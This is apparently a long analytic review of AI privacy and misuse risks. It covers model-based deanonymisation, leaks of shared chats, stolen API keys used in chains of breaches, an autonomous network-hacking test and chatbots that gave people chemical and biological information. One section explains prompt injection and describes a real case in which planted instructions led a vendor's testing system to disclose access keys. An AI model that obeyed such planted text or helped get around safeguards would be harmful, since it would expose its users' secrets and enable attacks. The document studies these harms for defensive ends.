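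Fable 5.2 also identified the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. The figure was 69% for people with more than 500 posts and comments in the same forum over the previous year, and 2% for people with none. A username can link a throwaway post to years of other posts by the same person, even though it is not a legal name.

These averages understate the danger to people the model can recognise. When Fable 5.2 reported at least 25% confidence on the public texts, it was right 87% of the time, so a user could discard its less confident answers. The model's familiarity with the writer mattered most. It named none of the conference reviewers it rated as unknown to it, but correctly attributed 76% of the reviews by those it rated most familiar. Memorisation and inference overlap here, because the model recognises the writer of a new text from what it learned in training. Deleting old posts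 does not remove that information from an existing model.

Web access extends the risk to people whose details the model has not memorised. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) studied 338 Hacker News forum users who had publicly linked their LinkedIn profiles. After the researchers removed direct identifiers, an AI agent correctly identified 226 of them (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each search cost between $1 and $4. These users had not tried to hide their identities, so people who do are probably harder to identify.

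Wrong answers can also do harm, and their share depends on how many of the targets are findable at all. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for precision, the share of named people who are the right ones:

Precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of targets who have a true match among the candidates. T is the share of those targets the system names correctly, M is the share it names wrongly, and F is the share of targets without a match that it names anyway. Suppose T is 45%, M is zero and F is 1%. If every target has a match, every name the system gives is right. If only one target in 100 has a match, precision falls to 31%, so most of the names are wrong. An attacker can avoid this by acting only on high-confidence matches. The researchers estimated that even if only one target in 10,000 had a match, their system could correctly name 9% of the targets with matches at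 90% precision.

### Minor disclosures that combine

*Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) shows ChatGPT's research tool finding the name of one person's cat in the code of a web page. This seemingly harmless detail can be sensitive because websites often use pet names as answers to security questions. AI products may also suggest searches for personal information. *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta AI began prompting Kalie Robins to look into information about her own family after she shared a video of herself singing with her daughter.

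KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disclosure*, offer a legal account of how small disclosures become harmful. They call a privacy harm compositional if it meets three conditions:

1. Every step is lawful on its own.
2. The harm would not have happened without each step.
3. The outcome breaks the norms of the setting in which the person first shared the information.

The third condition comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that privacy depends on whether information flows in ways that suit its original setting, not on secrecy alone.

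Their main example is a cancer survivor who is legally allowed to withhold the diagnosis from insurers. The survivor tells a chatbot about a fear of relapse, and the chatbot's memory feature saves it. Later the survivor asks it for help with an insurance form. The draft doesn't mention cancer, but it refers to regular hospital visits and a "health-related" career break. The survivor submits the draft, and the insurer's software raises the price. Neither company would find the harm in a review of its own system, because the memory feature is secure and the insurer's software handled its input correctly.

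This explains well why checking one company at a time can fail, but it is an argument without an experiment, so it does not show how common such chains are. The example works only if the survivor does not notice the hints in the draft. The first condition is also too strict for our purposes because it excludes extortion, identity theft and any other chain that ends in a crime. The other two conditions describe those chains well.

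Mireshghallah and Li's argument is instead about research priorities. They classified 1,322 papers on AI privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. Of these, 48.4% dealt with training-data leakage and 43.6% with direct exposure of users' chats. The remaining 8% covered leaks through AI agents, inference of personal attributes and the gathering of scattered facts. They consider word-for-word leakage of pre-training data "overrated" but take memorisation during fine-tuning seriously, citing work in which fine-tuning raised memorisation from 0–5% to 60–75%.

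Later measurements mostly support Mireshghallah and Li's ranking. Base models rarely copied long passages when prompted with everyday sentences, while Fable 5.2 identified who wrote more than half of a large set of anonymous reviews. But Mireshghallah and Li go too far in treating text that appeared fewer than four times in training as no significant risk. Comma reproduced passages that appeared only once in its training data, and the paper they cite for the claim is the 2021 study that recovered contact details from GPT-2. They also cannot show that researchers have the wrong priorities by counting papers without estimating how much harm each kind of incident causes.

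### From disclosure to crime

Different crimes require different combinations of personal facts. An extortionist needs a secret and the name of the person it belongs to. An anonymous post about an affair reveals the secret, and a model may be able to identify the author. An identity thief may need only a birth date and the answer to a security question. A stalker often knows the victim's name already and wants to find their pseudonymous accounts or the places they usually go.

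Cost is the main limit on targeting a whole group. At $1 to $4 a search, investigating 10,000 members of a forum would cost $10,000 to $40,000, which a government looking for dissidents or a well-funded fraud ring could afford. Lermen and colleagues also warn of a chilling effect on speech. This makes the harm societal, because even people who were never identified may stop posting about their illness, their employer or their government.

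Experiments support some of these steps. Lermen and colleagues cite a study in which AI agents compiled comprehensive profiles of 88% of their targets from public information, then wrote phishing emails that drew about as many clicks as emails written by human experts. The study is evidence that agents can gather public facts about people, but not that models memorise personal data.

None of these works traces an actual crime to personal data that a model had memorised. Only experiments show the link, and the memorisation experiments stop before anybody uses the disclosed data against its owner. The real incidents that Mireshghallah and Li describe mostly involve exposed conversations, stolen databases and online searches. Such a crime would be hard to trace, because a memorised phone number has usually been on a website too, so the victim could not tell which source the criminal used.

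Still, memorised data is a poor source for a criminal. In the French test by Nazare and colleagues, the larger Llama model gave a phone number in 2,108 outputs, but only 111 of the numbers were correct. A criminal would have had to sort each correct number from about 18 wrong ones. A search engine or a stolen database is usually more reliable. Identification is the more worrying of the two risks because it can reveal something that no website states.

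### Protections in training and their limits

Deduplication removes repeated text before training, which weakens the main cause of memorisation. *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which deduplication substantially reduced the extraction of training data. It also cites a finding that approximate copies can cause memorisation, so removing exact duplicates is not enough. Even after deduplication, a model may memorise a passage that appears only once.

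Zhao and colleagues compared several other protections. They fine-tuned two open-weight models on 5,000 artificial medical records and added 100 more about invented patients who each took a medicine with a made-up name. Some of the added records appeared once and others up to 64 times. The medicine names existed nowhere else, so a model that predicted them well must have learned them from these records.

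Removing personal identifiers barely reduced how much the models leaked, because the filter replaced names and addresses but left the secret, which was a medicine. This result was partly due to the test's design, since the secret was not a conventional identifier. But a rare drug or an unusual job can also identify a real person.

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can influence the trained model, usually by capping each record's effect and adding random noise. Formally, take any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible trained models. The method must satisfy

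P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection. In their main test, Zhao and colleagues set ε to 8 and δ to 0.00001. Since e⁸ is about 3,000, one record could in theory make some outcomes almost 3,000 times as likely, which is a weak guarantee. The guarantee is weaker still for a record that appears 64 times. In practice the method protected records much better than the guarantee requires, and leakage stayed low even for the most repeated records. However, the resulting model predicted new medical records less well than the models from most of the other methods.

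The best compromise was to have another model rewrite each record, replacing rare details with plausible fictional ones. However, this method offers no formal privacy guarantee, and it changes the facts. In one example, the rewrite turned the invented medicine into a real cancer drug. A hospital studying rare diseases could lose the details it needs, and if it used an outside company's model, it would first have to send that company the original records.

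Removing data after training is harder. DFM Decoder was made by training Comma further on data that was two-thirds Danish. Under deliberate extraction, long copied passages still appeared in 11.4% of its outputs, down from 13.6% for Comma. Nazare and colleagues also cite research in which a fact deleted from a model in English could usually still be retrieved in Spanish or Chinese.

These measures do much less against inference, since a model can identify the author of a text written long after its training ended. Refusals offer little protection at present. Of the models Desai and colleagues tested, the two Claude models refused most often, but for fewer than 2% of texts. Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can reliably detect such searches, because each step looks like ordinary summarising or ranking. Asking an AI to disguise their style gives writers only partial protection.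 On Reddit comments, it cut Claude Opus 5.5's success rate at identifying authors from 16.8% to 10.4%.

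## Leaks from AI products and breaches that lead to further breaches

An AI product can have a serious data leak even if its model has memorised nothing. To be useful, an assistant often has to keep past conversations, open its user's email and files, and log in to other services. This gives the software around the model access to sensitive data, which an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong setting or an overly broad permission, can expose. The city's parking chatbot had a flaw of this kind.

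Companies that build on another developer's model also hold an access key, a secret code that their software sends with each request. The developer uses it to identify and bill the customer. Anyone who copies the key can send requests that appear to come from that customer. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that the spread of AI through the country's systems "almost certainly" gives attackers more to attack.

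### How hostile text can misdirect an assistant

An assistant's model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any document it is reading as one sequence of tokens. Well-designed conventional software keeps commands separate from data, but a language model has to work out from the text which instructions to follow. It may therefore obey an order hidden in an incoming email as if the user had given it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Developers train models to ignore such orders, but the training does not always work.

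If an AI assistant can only write summaries for its user, the worst that hostile text in its input can do is make a summary misleading. The danger is much greater if the assistant can also open private files and send messages, because the text can then cause it to send secrets to an outsider. Removing either ability would prevent that leak, but many customers want an assistant because it can do both.

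Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on misuse of the company's Claude models, describes one real case. A Russian-speaking criminal planted hostile instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system, which then disclosed the vendor's access keys for several AI providers. The attacker switched to those keys and continued attacking the vendor and others. A follow-on campaign targeted about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. It aimed to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed.

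### Shared conversations in search results

The best-known leaks of 2025 happened without an attacker. When someone pressed the "share" button in Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, it created a web page with a copy of the conversation. Users typically meant to send the link to a friend or colleague. But *Elon Musk's xAI Published Hundreds Of Thousands Of Grok Chatbot Conversations* (Martin, 2025) reported that xAI also left the pages open to search engines without warning anyone. Google estimated at the time that there were more than 370,000 conversations. The BBC's *Hundreds of thousands of Grok chats exposed in Google results* described a later search that found nearly 300,000, so the exact number is uncertain.

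The pages contained intimate medical and psychological questions, names, at least one password, and files that users had uploaded. They also contained instructions for making illegal drugs and a bomb, methods of suicide, and a plan to assassinate Musk. *Grok Chatbot Leaks Hundreds of Thousands of User Conversations via Search Engines* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, describes both privacy violations and public access to dangerous instructions.

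A single sharing flaw exposed both kinds of material, but the dangerous pages existed only because Grok had already failed by giving someone those instructions. Publication made that failure worse because people who find the pages through a search engine never send Grok a request, so refusal training, classifiers and account monitoring cannot stop them.

It is unclear how much harm followed. Martin thought that security engineers and safety testers had probably written some of the dangerous prompts, and an exposed recipe is little help to someone who could find it elsewhere. Neither Martin nor the BBC described a crime that began with one of these pages. Martin did find petty exploitation by marketers, who were staging Grok conversations to promote businesses in search results.

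Google indexed more than 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations even though OpenAI had asked users to opt in and warned them that the conversations could appear in search results, according to Nolan (2025) in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot*. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* describes a much larger collection that a researcher had gathered, including alleged non-disclosure agreements and conversations about relationships.

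OpenAI withdrew the feature, but Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) reported that about 110,000 ChatGPT conversations remained in the Internet Archive after OpenAI had removed nearly 50,000 from Google's index. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* reported that a researcher had found more than 130,000 conversations there with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and other chatbots.

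The same thing happened to Claude users in July 2026. Nolan (2026), in *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot*, reported that some of the conversations contained names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Leaking a wallet key is particularly serious because a thief may need nothing else to take the money. Anthropic replied that it doesn't give search engines a directory of shared chats, and that nobody can discover a link unless people share it. That doesn't help someone who shared a link expecting only one colleague to read the page. The search that revealed the chats soon stopped working, but many of the links stayed live.

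By then, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Anthropic had all faced versions of this problem. A link that opens without a login is effectively public once it appears somewhere that search engines or archives crawl. Companies could require recipients to sign in, though this would make sharing less convenient.

### A stolen key and the attacks that followed

Journalists found the exposed conversations but could not trace what strangers did with them. Anthropic could see what attackers asked Claude to do, so its September report follows them through several steps. The report's cyber cases are the best documented examples of one breach leading to another.

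ShinyHunters is a criminal collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. Anthropic banned several groups of users it suspected of being affiliates. In several intrusions, these attackers stole a target company's AI access keys from its software vendors, so a company could lose its keys through a vendor's poor security.

The attackers used one stolen key for about three weeks. In that time they broke into a French retail chain, probed a digital identity platform and continued an attack on a nonprofit they had already breached. One of them also worked on an online shop for stolen payment card data.

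Attackers can resell a stolen key or use it for computing that its owner pays for. The key also helps them evade account monitoring, so a leak at one company can weaken a safeguard that protects many others. This is the strongest reason to treat these events as a cascade and not just several crimes by the same people. The retailer might not have been safe even without the leak, since the attackers could have opened a new account or stolen another key.

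Stolen keys can also create a feedback loop, because attacks that use them may yield more keys. Stolen keys are also sold. One group sold discounted access to "Claude" but secretly used a different model. It also stole its customers' Anthropic credentials and sold them to other resellers. Anthropic does not estimate how many new keys each stolen key leads to, so it is impossible to tell whether the loop is growing. Cancelling keys sooner would weaken the loop.

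### One supplier, many customers

Another suspected affiliate broke into a software provider and stole data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The attackers also took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. In a separate intrusion, an attacker used Claude to help take data from thousands of another provider's customers.

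In these cases, a breach at a shared provider exposed customers who may have had no connection to one another. Good security of their own would not have protected the data the provider held. The harm can therefore depend more on how many organisations use the provider than on how sophisticated the attack is.

Stolen data can also lead to further crimes. Suspected affiliates stole hundreds of thousands of national identifiers and millions of payment card records from a technology provider. A bank can replace a card within days, but a fraudster may be able to use a national identifier for decades.

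In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and breached at least 14. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen AI keys. One data theft yielded about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

The hacktivist combined the new material with tens of millions of rows from older breaches, including national health identifiers, to create a dark web search service where anyone could look up people affiliated with a political movement by name. The older breaches may have had nothing to do with politics, but combining them with party records turned them into a tool for intimidation. Anthropic found that one person had built the whole platform.

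### Hotel guests as espionage targets

In an espionage case, attackers used data from one breach to help choose their next victims. They compromised at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, then combined guest records from hotel systems with data stolen from guests' own devices. This helped them focus on people connected with Ukraine, including government officials and drone manufacturers. Anthropic's evidence was consistent with public reporting that links the attackers to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group associated with the Russian state.

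The harm from a leaked hotel guest list depends heavily on who obtains it and what they already know. An intelligence service can use the list to learn where an official is staying and when, even though the hotel might regard it as fairly routine business data.

The guest data came from conventional computer systems, not from an AI product. AI agents helped run the wider operation, which targeted more than 20 organisations, and helped organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. People made the targeting decisions. Microsoft described the same hotel method in July 2026, so this case has some outside support.

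### A year of banned accounts

Anthropic warns that the cases it selected for its September report are the most notable and novel activity it found and "aren't typical misuse". The cases show that such cascades happen, but not how often. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The study compares each account's activity with a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques and gives it a risk score from 0 to 100.

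Most of these people wanted help preparing attacks. About two-thirds used Claude to develop malware, while only 54 of the 832 (6.5%) used it to move between computers inside a victim's network. The autonomous operations in the September report were therefore unusual, at least until early 2026.

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that more attackers are using AI and that their activity is becoming more dangerous, though they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. Requests for work inside victims' networks became more common, which gives some support to the conclusion about danger. The claim that more attackers are using AI is weaker, because the researchers included only accounts with enough detail to classify. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's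 worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) describes these 832 accounts as only a subset of those banned, so a rising share of riskier accounts among them cannot show that the total number of attackers has grown.

The risk score also does not estimate harm. It adds points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Someone who builds working malware but never uses it can still score highly, whereas multiplying the probabilities of each step would give zero expected harm if the malware had no chance of being used. The researchers designed the score to help decide whom to investigate, and addition makes sense for that purpose. But a rise from 33% to 56% does not mean that the damage rose by the same proportion.

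### Tests on a simulated company network

Records of misuse are weak evidence of what the strongest models could do without safeguards. On 1 December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported a test of this in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with fairly strong security controls. In earlier tests the institute planted a weak route for models to find, but this time it did not. Three OpenAI models tried to compromise the network without human help or the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use.

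| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. The headline refers to the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74% on this network, and they can't be used to estimate the success rate on other networks.

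Some of the test conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error gave them more initial access than the institute intended, roughly what an attacker would have after gaining a first foothold. The network had automated defences but no security team watching it. It was also smaller than most corporate networks, so there were fewer ways in but less to search. The institute regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because success on one network does not show the limit of a model's abilities.

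Results were more mixed on harder targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an outside evaluation that included real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any in the top "Elite" category. Together, the tests show that some models can carry out a complete attack on a reasonably secure network for a few hundred dollars, but not that these models could defeat an alert security team.

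Still, the pace is remarkable. No model had completed even the institute's small, weakly defended network until Claude Mythos Preview did so in a test reported in April 2026.

Restricting access to such abilities also makes that access worth stealing. OpenAI offers a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 only to approved security users. Anthropic has seen criminals try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes. An attacker who steals an approved user's key could get weaker safeguards as well as free computing, though the developer might still detect the misuse.

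### How much would have happened without AI

Most of the initial breaches could probably have happened without AI. Criminals stole passwords, exploited unpatched systems and extorted companies long before they had AI, and Anthropic concludes that no operation in its September report depended on an entirely novel technique. That is true of the types of attack, but some attackers used Claude to find previously unknown flaws in particular products. Before the Astra models appeared, the NCSC similarly expected AI to increase the volume and impact of intrusions up to 2027 mainly by enhancing existing methods, according to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*.

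Anthropic argues that AI has made these attacks faster and less labour-intensive. In the cases it describes, some breaches took two or three hours, and individual attackers handled dozens of victims at once. But its claim that such campaigns would recently have needed many skilled people is expert judgement, because it has no comparison group of similar attackers working without AI. The company also sees only activity on its own models and has an interest in showing that it catches serious criminals.

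The cases may also understate the danger. Anthropic describes only the operations it detected. It found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, so the attackers in these cases were using weaker ones.

AI probably contributed more after the first breach than during it. A gang that steals data from 200 companies has to work out what each file contains, which logins still work and who might pay. Gangs used to leave much of their stolen data unused because they had too few people to sort it. AI agents can sort the data from every victim in parallel, which raises the chance that one breach leads to another.

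When one breach leads to another, defenders can also have less time to interrupt the attack. In one intrusion by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, a single stolen developer token led to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A company that reviews its security alerts each morning could easily not discover such an attack until after the data was gone.

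## Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information given to users

Most of the science behind chemical and biological weapons has been public for decades, and models learn some of it in training. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that training data include scientific papers, books and online discussions, from which models learn about proteins, virology and genetic engineering.

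CBRN information is harder to keep out of a model than a single string like a phone number, because much of it consists of general patterns, such as how viruses infect cells, that run through thousands of texts. A model without that knowledge would also be of little use to a medical student. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) points out that restricting biological data could slow research, so scientists can't easily stop publishing it. Developers therefore rely heavily on refusal training and classifiers to control what a model outputs.

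When a chatbot gives chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information to someone who wants a weapon, there is usually both a technical flaw (a failed safeguard) and deliberate misuse. Either can happen without the other. If a student asks out of curiosity and gets the same answer, the safeguard has still failed, but the student has not misused the chatbot. A scientist who hides their aims could misuse a model whose safeguards are working as designed.

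### Finding, combining and solving problems

People often answer worries about models giving users CBRN information by saying that it is already on the internet. The strength of this argument depends on whether the model helps someone find public facts, combine them, or solve problems that come up in practice.

The argument that generative AI adds little risk because the information is already available is strongest for finding facts, since search engines already do that. A model may still save users time by sorting reliable sources from contradictory and misleading ones.

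Combining information is different because the plan that connects the facts may not be public even when every fact is. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* describes the concern as a non-expert turning dispersed information into a coherent plan with less time, skill and judgement than the task used to need. It measures help with writing a plan from scratch separately from help with improving an existing one, which is useful because someone who already has a plan probably knows more to begin with. Alexe (2026), in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, argues that chatbots can also make people with some relevant background more confident by helping them check whether an idea is feasible.

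Solving practical problems often takes tacit knowledge, meaning skill that is hard to put into words, such as recognising by eye that a reaction has finished. Epoch AI describes a virology test made up of practical questions whose answers are not supposed to be findable online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. By September 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude had gone from below the experts' level to comfortably above it within a year. These results make it hard to argue that models only repeat what a search would find.

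But experts disagree about how far these written answers help someone doing laboratory work. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* documents three 2024 models giving accurate guidance on a demanding laboratory task, and concludes that models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. The specialists surveyed in Bajema and Zarka's *Revolution or Evolution?* (2025) consistently cautioned that AI cannot replace hands-on expertise. RAND's evidence shows that a model can describe the work correctly, but it would take trials of practical ability to show whether a novice could then do it.

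### What experts obtained from chatbots

In April 2026, scientists who test chatbots for dangerous answers shared more than a dozen conversations with The New York Times, according to its article *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). An AI company had hired one of them, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, to test a chatbot before its release. The chatbot gave him a plan for an attack that covered points he had not thought to ask about. The company then added some safeguards, which Relman considered insufficient. Another scientist received about 8,000 words of laboratory instructions. They were not entirely accurate, but he thought they could still have helped someone with bad intentions.

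OpenAI, Google and Anthropic replied that the conversations were not detailed enough to let anyone cause harm. Google added that its newest models would refuse the more serious requests. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished "plausible-sounding text" from what a person would need to act.

The newspaper also showed the conversations to seven outside experts. One called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic", and another thought the logistical details could help skilled biologists refine a plan. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could build a virus, any more than they could take apart a Swiss watch and put it back together. He was more concerned about experienced people using AI.

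A beginner would probably get less than these conversations suggest, because the people asking were experts who knew which questions to ask and could judge the answers. A beginner given the same 8,000 words would not know which parts were wrong.

### ChatGPT users who asked about poisons and biological weapons

In June 2025, OpenAI warned that its models might soon provide "novice uplift", meaning they could help people with little scientific knowledge create dangerous weapons. Fortune (2025) quoted the company's Johannes Heidecke as saying he was more worried about people copying threats that experts already understand than about entirely new ones.

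The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that people had begun that summer to ask ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. Hundreds of users around the world had done so, according to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026). Biology and terrorism experts later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". Employees said that a high school biology student could have followed some of the instructions. OpenAI banned the users but reportedly did not tell the authorities. US law did not require it to, according to *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (CybersecAsia, 2026).

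The Journal also described a dispute inside OpenAI, summarised in The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. The company had internally rated GPT-5 as high-risk because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, yet the company lowered the rating that autumn. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because refusals could block health researchers. That concern is legitimate, but it does not explain why health researchers would need poison instructions at a high school level.

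OpenAI told the Journal most of the requests concerned poisons. It said it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, evaluates the models before release, and can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information. It also said it refers requests to law enforcement when it judges them credible, real-world dangers. If the company followed that policy, it must have decided that none of these users met the standard.

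These accounts are good evidence that the first steps of a cascade occur in ordinary use. People asked for dangerous information, safeguards failed for some of them, and some of the answers were usable. The accounts are much weaker evidence about how often this happens, what the people intended, and whether harm followed. The figure of "hundreds" includes only the people OpenAI noticed, and nobody has published how many received an accurate answer. Some of those who asked may have been novelists, worried parents or people testing the chatbot's limits. Neither Pearl nor The Decoder describes anyone who went on to make a poison.

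Pearl objects that reliable books are, for now, probably more dangerous than AI models. He mentions a report that members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group, asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles to make them jump, and used the motorcycles in an attack. A good book on off-road riding would probably have helped them just as much.

The objection works for finding facts but less well for other kinds of help. A book cannot adjust an explanation to a confused reader or answer a follow-up question, whereas employees described ChatGPT as giving its instructions "patiently". However, OpenAI could see these requests and ban the people who made them, which a publisher cannot do with its readers. That advantage disappears if somebody runs an open-weight model on their own computer. Pearl thinks uncensored open-weight models could reach today's frontier capabilities in perhaps two years,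 partly through distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one).

Private use would also make early warning harder. Intelligence services have traditionally watched for suspicious purchases, laboratory activity and the movements of trained people. Alexe points out that someone can now do much of the early research in a conversation with a chatbot, which leaves none of those signs.

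### Five research projects on Claude

Most of the ChatGPT users seem to have been amateurs who said fairly openly what they wanted. The people in the biological section of Anthropic's September 2026 report were working scientists backed by institutions, and none of them said they wanted to make a weapon. In all five cases, people accessed Claude from regions where Anthropic does not offer it and took steps to avoid detection. Anthropic knew of no other company that had published such evidence about its own platform.

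| Case | The work | What the classifiers did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A grant application for experiments that would make a virus more harmful, planned for a military research institute | Blocked every exchange about the application |
| 2 | Plans for research on how a dangerous animal virus adapts to mammals | Kept the researcher on Anthropic's weakest models |
| 3 | A grant application on how a family of viruses disables the immune system | Did not block it |
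| 4 | A catalogue of venom toxins and software for designing new ones, with painkillers among the goals | Let most of it through |
| 5 | The redesign of several toxins for a national research programme, presented largely as medicine | Let most of it through |

The classifiers were effective in the first two cases because the work was of a kind Anthropic had built them to block, such as making pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. A classifier can detect that subject without information about why somebody is asking about it.

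The classifiers were meant to stop novices from obtaining the means to make known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects, and the other three projects fell outside that target. In the third case, the stated aim was to weaken a virus, so Claude drafted the whole application, from the central hypothesis to the statistics, in about an hour. The toxin projects concerned new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. Anthropic says it let this work through by design, so if any of these projects was misuse, it did not depend on a malfunction.

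Even in the first two cases, the safeguards held only partly. The researcher in the second case exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic estimates that the weaker models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and much less uplift than its stronger models would have given. That is plausible, but the company is judging its own safeguards. In the first case, the people behind the access regained it within days of being banned, and Claude later gave editorial help with documents from the same research. The classifiers limited how much help the scientists got from Claude but did not end either project, and users refused by one company's model can still try another's.

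Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states. It found about 35 distinct research efforts, "most of them ordinary civilian science", and some with notable dual-use potential. McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, described all 35 as potentially concerning, but Anthropic did not. Anthropic does not say how many were concerning, so we cannot tell from the search how common such work is.

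### Why intent is so hard to judge

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because identifying them could put them in danger. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before its release, as calling the cases examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. The published evidence does not establish that, and Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company does not know whether anyone meant to turn the research in the first case into a weapon.

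The difficulty is partly that the same scientific knowledge can be used for protection or harm. Knowing which genetic changes help an animal virus adapt to mammals could let health officials recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it could also help an attacker decide what to create. The text of an answer therefore doesn't show how someone will use it.

A capable person has no reason to state a harmful purpose. Anthropic regards open malice as a sign that someone is not very sophisticated. A researcher may not even know the purpose of their work. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. If they had described their work honestly to a chatbot, they could still have misled it.

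Even a good judge of intent would mostly flag innocent people, because so few researchers want to build a weapon. If 10,000 scientists ask dual-use questions and 10 of them mean harm, a reviewer who judges both groups with 90% accuracy will flag 9 of the 10, along with 999 of the other 9,990. Fewer than 1% of the flagged scientists are dangerous. A developer could obstruct a great deal of medicine by blocking everyone flagged, but would miss the nine dangerous scientists if it ignored the flags.

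The surrounding evidence in Anthropic's cases helps, but most of it is ambiguous. Anyone in an unsupported region has to hide their location to use Claude, so concealing it is weak evidence of a weapons programme. A military institute may be working on a vaccine for its soldiers. In the fifth case, the researcher told Claude to be vague in progress reports about the identities of a toxin and some viral proteins. That is more suspicious, though scientists also keep unpublished work confidential for ordinary reasons.

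Anthropic banned the accounts in the two toxin cases for breaking its rules on supported regions, which apply whatever the research is for. The bans are therefore not evidence that the work was dangerous, and a scientist doing the same work in a supported country would not have broken that rule. Anthropic concludes that developers need information about the account and the institution as well as the text, and it favours restricting the most capable biological tools to approved users.

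Together with the ChatGPT reports, these cases suggest that safeguards that screen for stated intent are best at identifying the people least able to carry out an attack. A professional with a laboratory and an ordinary-looking grant application is harder to spot than an amateur who asks for a poison, and could do far more with the information.

### Chemical, radiological and nuclear information

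Almost all the detailed public evidence concerns biology. The seven areas of harm in Anthropic's September report include biological misuse and conventional weapons, but not chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company may have found no notable cases, or it may have looked less closely for them.

Developers have a sensible reason to test for biological threats before nuclear and radiological ones. Boaz Barak of OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that materials are less of a barrier for biological threats, so security against them depends more on knowledge and laboratory skill being scarce. A chatbot can make that knowledge easier to get, but it cannot supply the materials for a nuclear or radiological weapon, such as plutonium. Another reason is that biological agents can spread far beyond the first target.

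The risk from chemical weapons is harder to dismiss. Most of the ChatGPT requests concerned poisons, and people who want to hurt someone have long been drawn to toxins, which are poisons that living things make. Alexe places toxins between improvised chemicals and complex biological weapons.

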